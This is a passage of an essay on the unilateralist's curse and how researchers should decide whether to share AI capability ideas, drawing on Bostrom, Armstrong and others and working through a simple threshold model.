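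In 1939, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and produce an enormous explosion. He assumed, correctly, that other scientists were doing similar experiments, and at first he told nobody. After war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which according to Bostrom and colleagues triggered the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues say it is too soon to tell whether he was wrong to speak.

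The curse is a reason for authors to be more cautious about sharing, while the evidence that they overrate their ideas is a reason to be less cautious. In the model, the two can cancel out. Suppose each of the four people overrates the idea and therefore estimates the value of sharing one unit too low. If each shares whenever her own estimate is above zero, she shares only when an unbiased estimate would be above 1, which is the best threshold for four people. They would share too rarely if they then raised their threshold by another unit to account for the curse, and too often if they corrected only for overrating.

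An author who is the only person with an idea should correct fully for overrating it, since the unilateralist's curse applies only when several people could each publish the same idea. The more people who have the idea, the stronger the case for caution. But Wentworth points out that an idea many people have probably can't stay secret for long. The curse therefore matters most for ideas that a few people share, and an author seldom knows how many others have had the same idea.

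The thresholds also assume that sharing is as likely to be harmful as helpful. But most capability ideas fail, and sharing those does no harm and may bring a correction. If the average value of sharing an idea were +1, a lone author should share hers even if she estimated its value at only slightly above −1, because her knowledge of other ideas would outweigh her worry about this one. Any adjustment for the curse should start from this lower threshold.

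Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse also works in reverse when any one person can block an action, because then the most pessimistic person decides. Conjecture's policy gave every member of a secret project a veto over sharing it more widely. If sharing a result would be worth +1 and five members judge this with the same errors as before, the chance that at least one of them wrongly objects is 58 percent. The company may have considered this risk acceptable, but it would have kept many harmless results secret.

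The unilateralist's curse matters less when later checks can catch a mistake. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives the example of a researcher whose computer search finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should pass it on, because later stages of drug development exist to catch dangerous side effects. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where society has no such protection, as with rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he counts future AI as all three. Engineers also test capability ideas, but they mainly look for what works, so an idea that is dangerous because it works will pass their tests.

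*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists people who did great good by acting against the judgment of those around them, such as Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler. It argues that tribal loyalty, punishment of dissenters and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already hold people back, so a general rule of conformity would mostly slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues concede that such a rule might not have done well in the past, though they suspect that people remember lone dissenters' successes better than their failures. The essay accepts that sharing weapons technology calls for special caution, but says that people who want others to hold back should argue from specific harms. For a capability idea, that means saying what it would do if it worked and who would use it.

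Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways for a group to avoid the unilateralist's curse, including a vote among everyone able to act. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety, and they settled on guidelines at a conference in February 1975. But people with the same capability idea usually don't know about each other, and holding a vote would mean revealing the idea. Bostrom and colleagues propose that each person instead imagine the vote and act only if she thinks a majority would approve. A researcher who does this should imagine voters who are less excited than she is and know how often such ideas fail.

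A commenter on the essay summed up his advice as "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." He wanted people to form their own views first and combine them before acting, because agreement is stronger evidence when people reach their conclusions separately. The researcher could write down her four numbers, ask two or three people she trusts for theirs before showing them hers, and act on the combined estimate. If they all formed their views by reading the same forum posts about secrecy, she should treat their answers as little more than one opinion.
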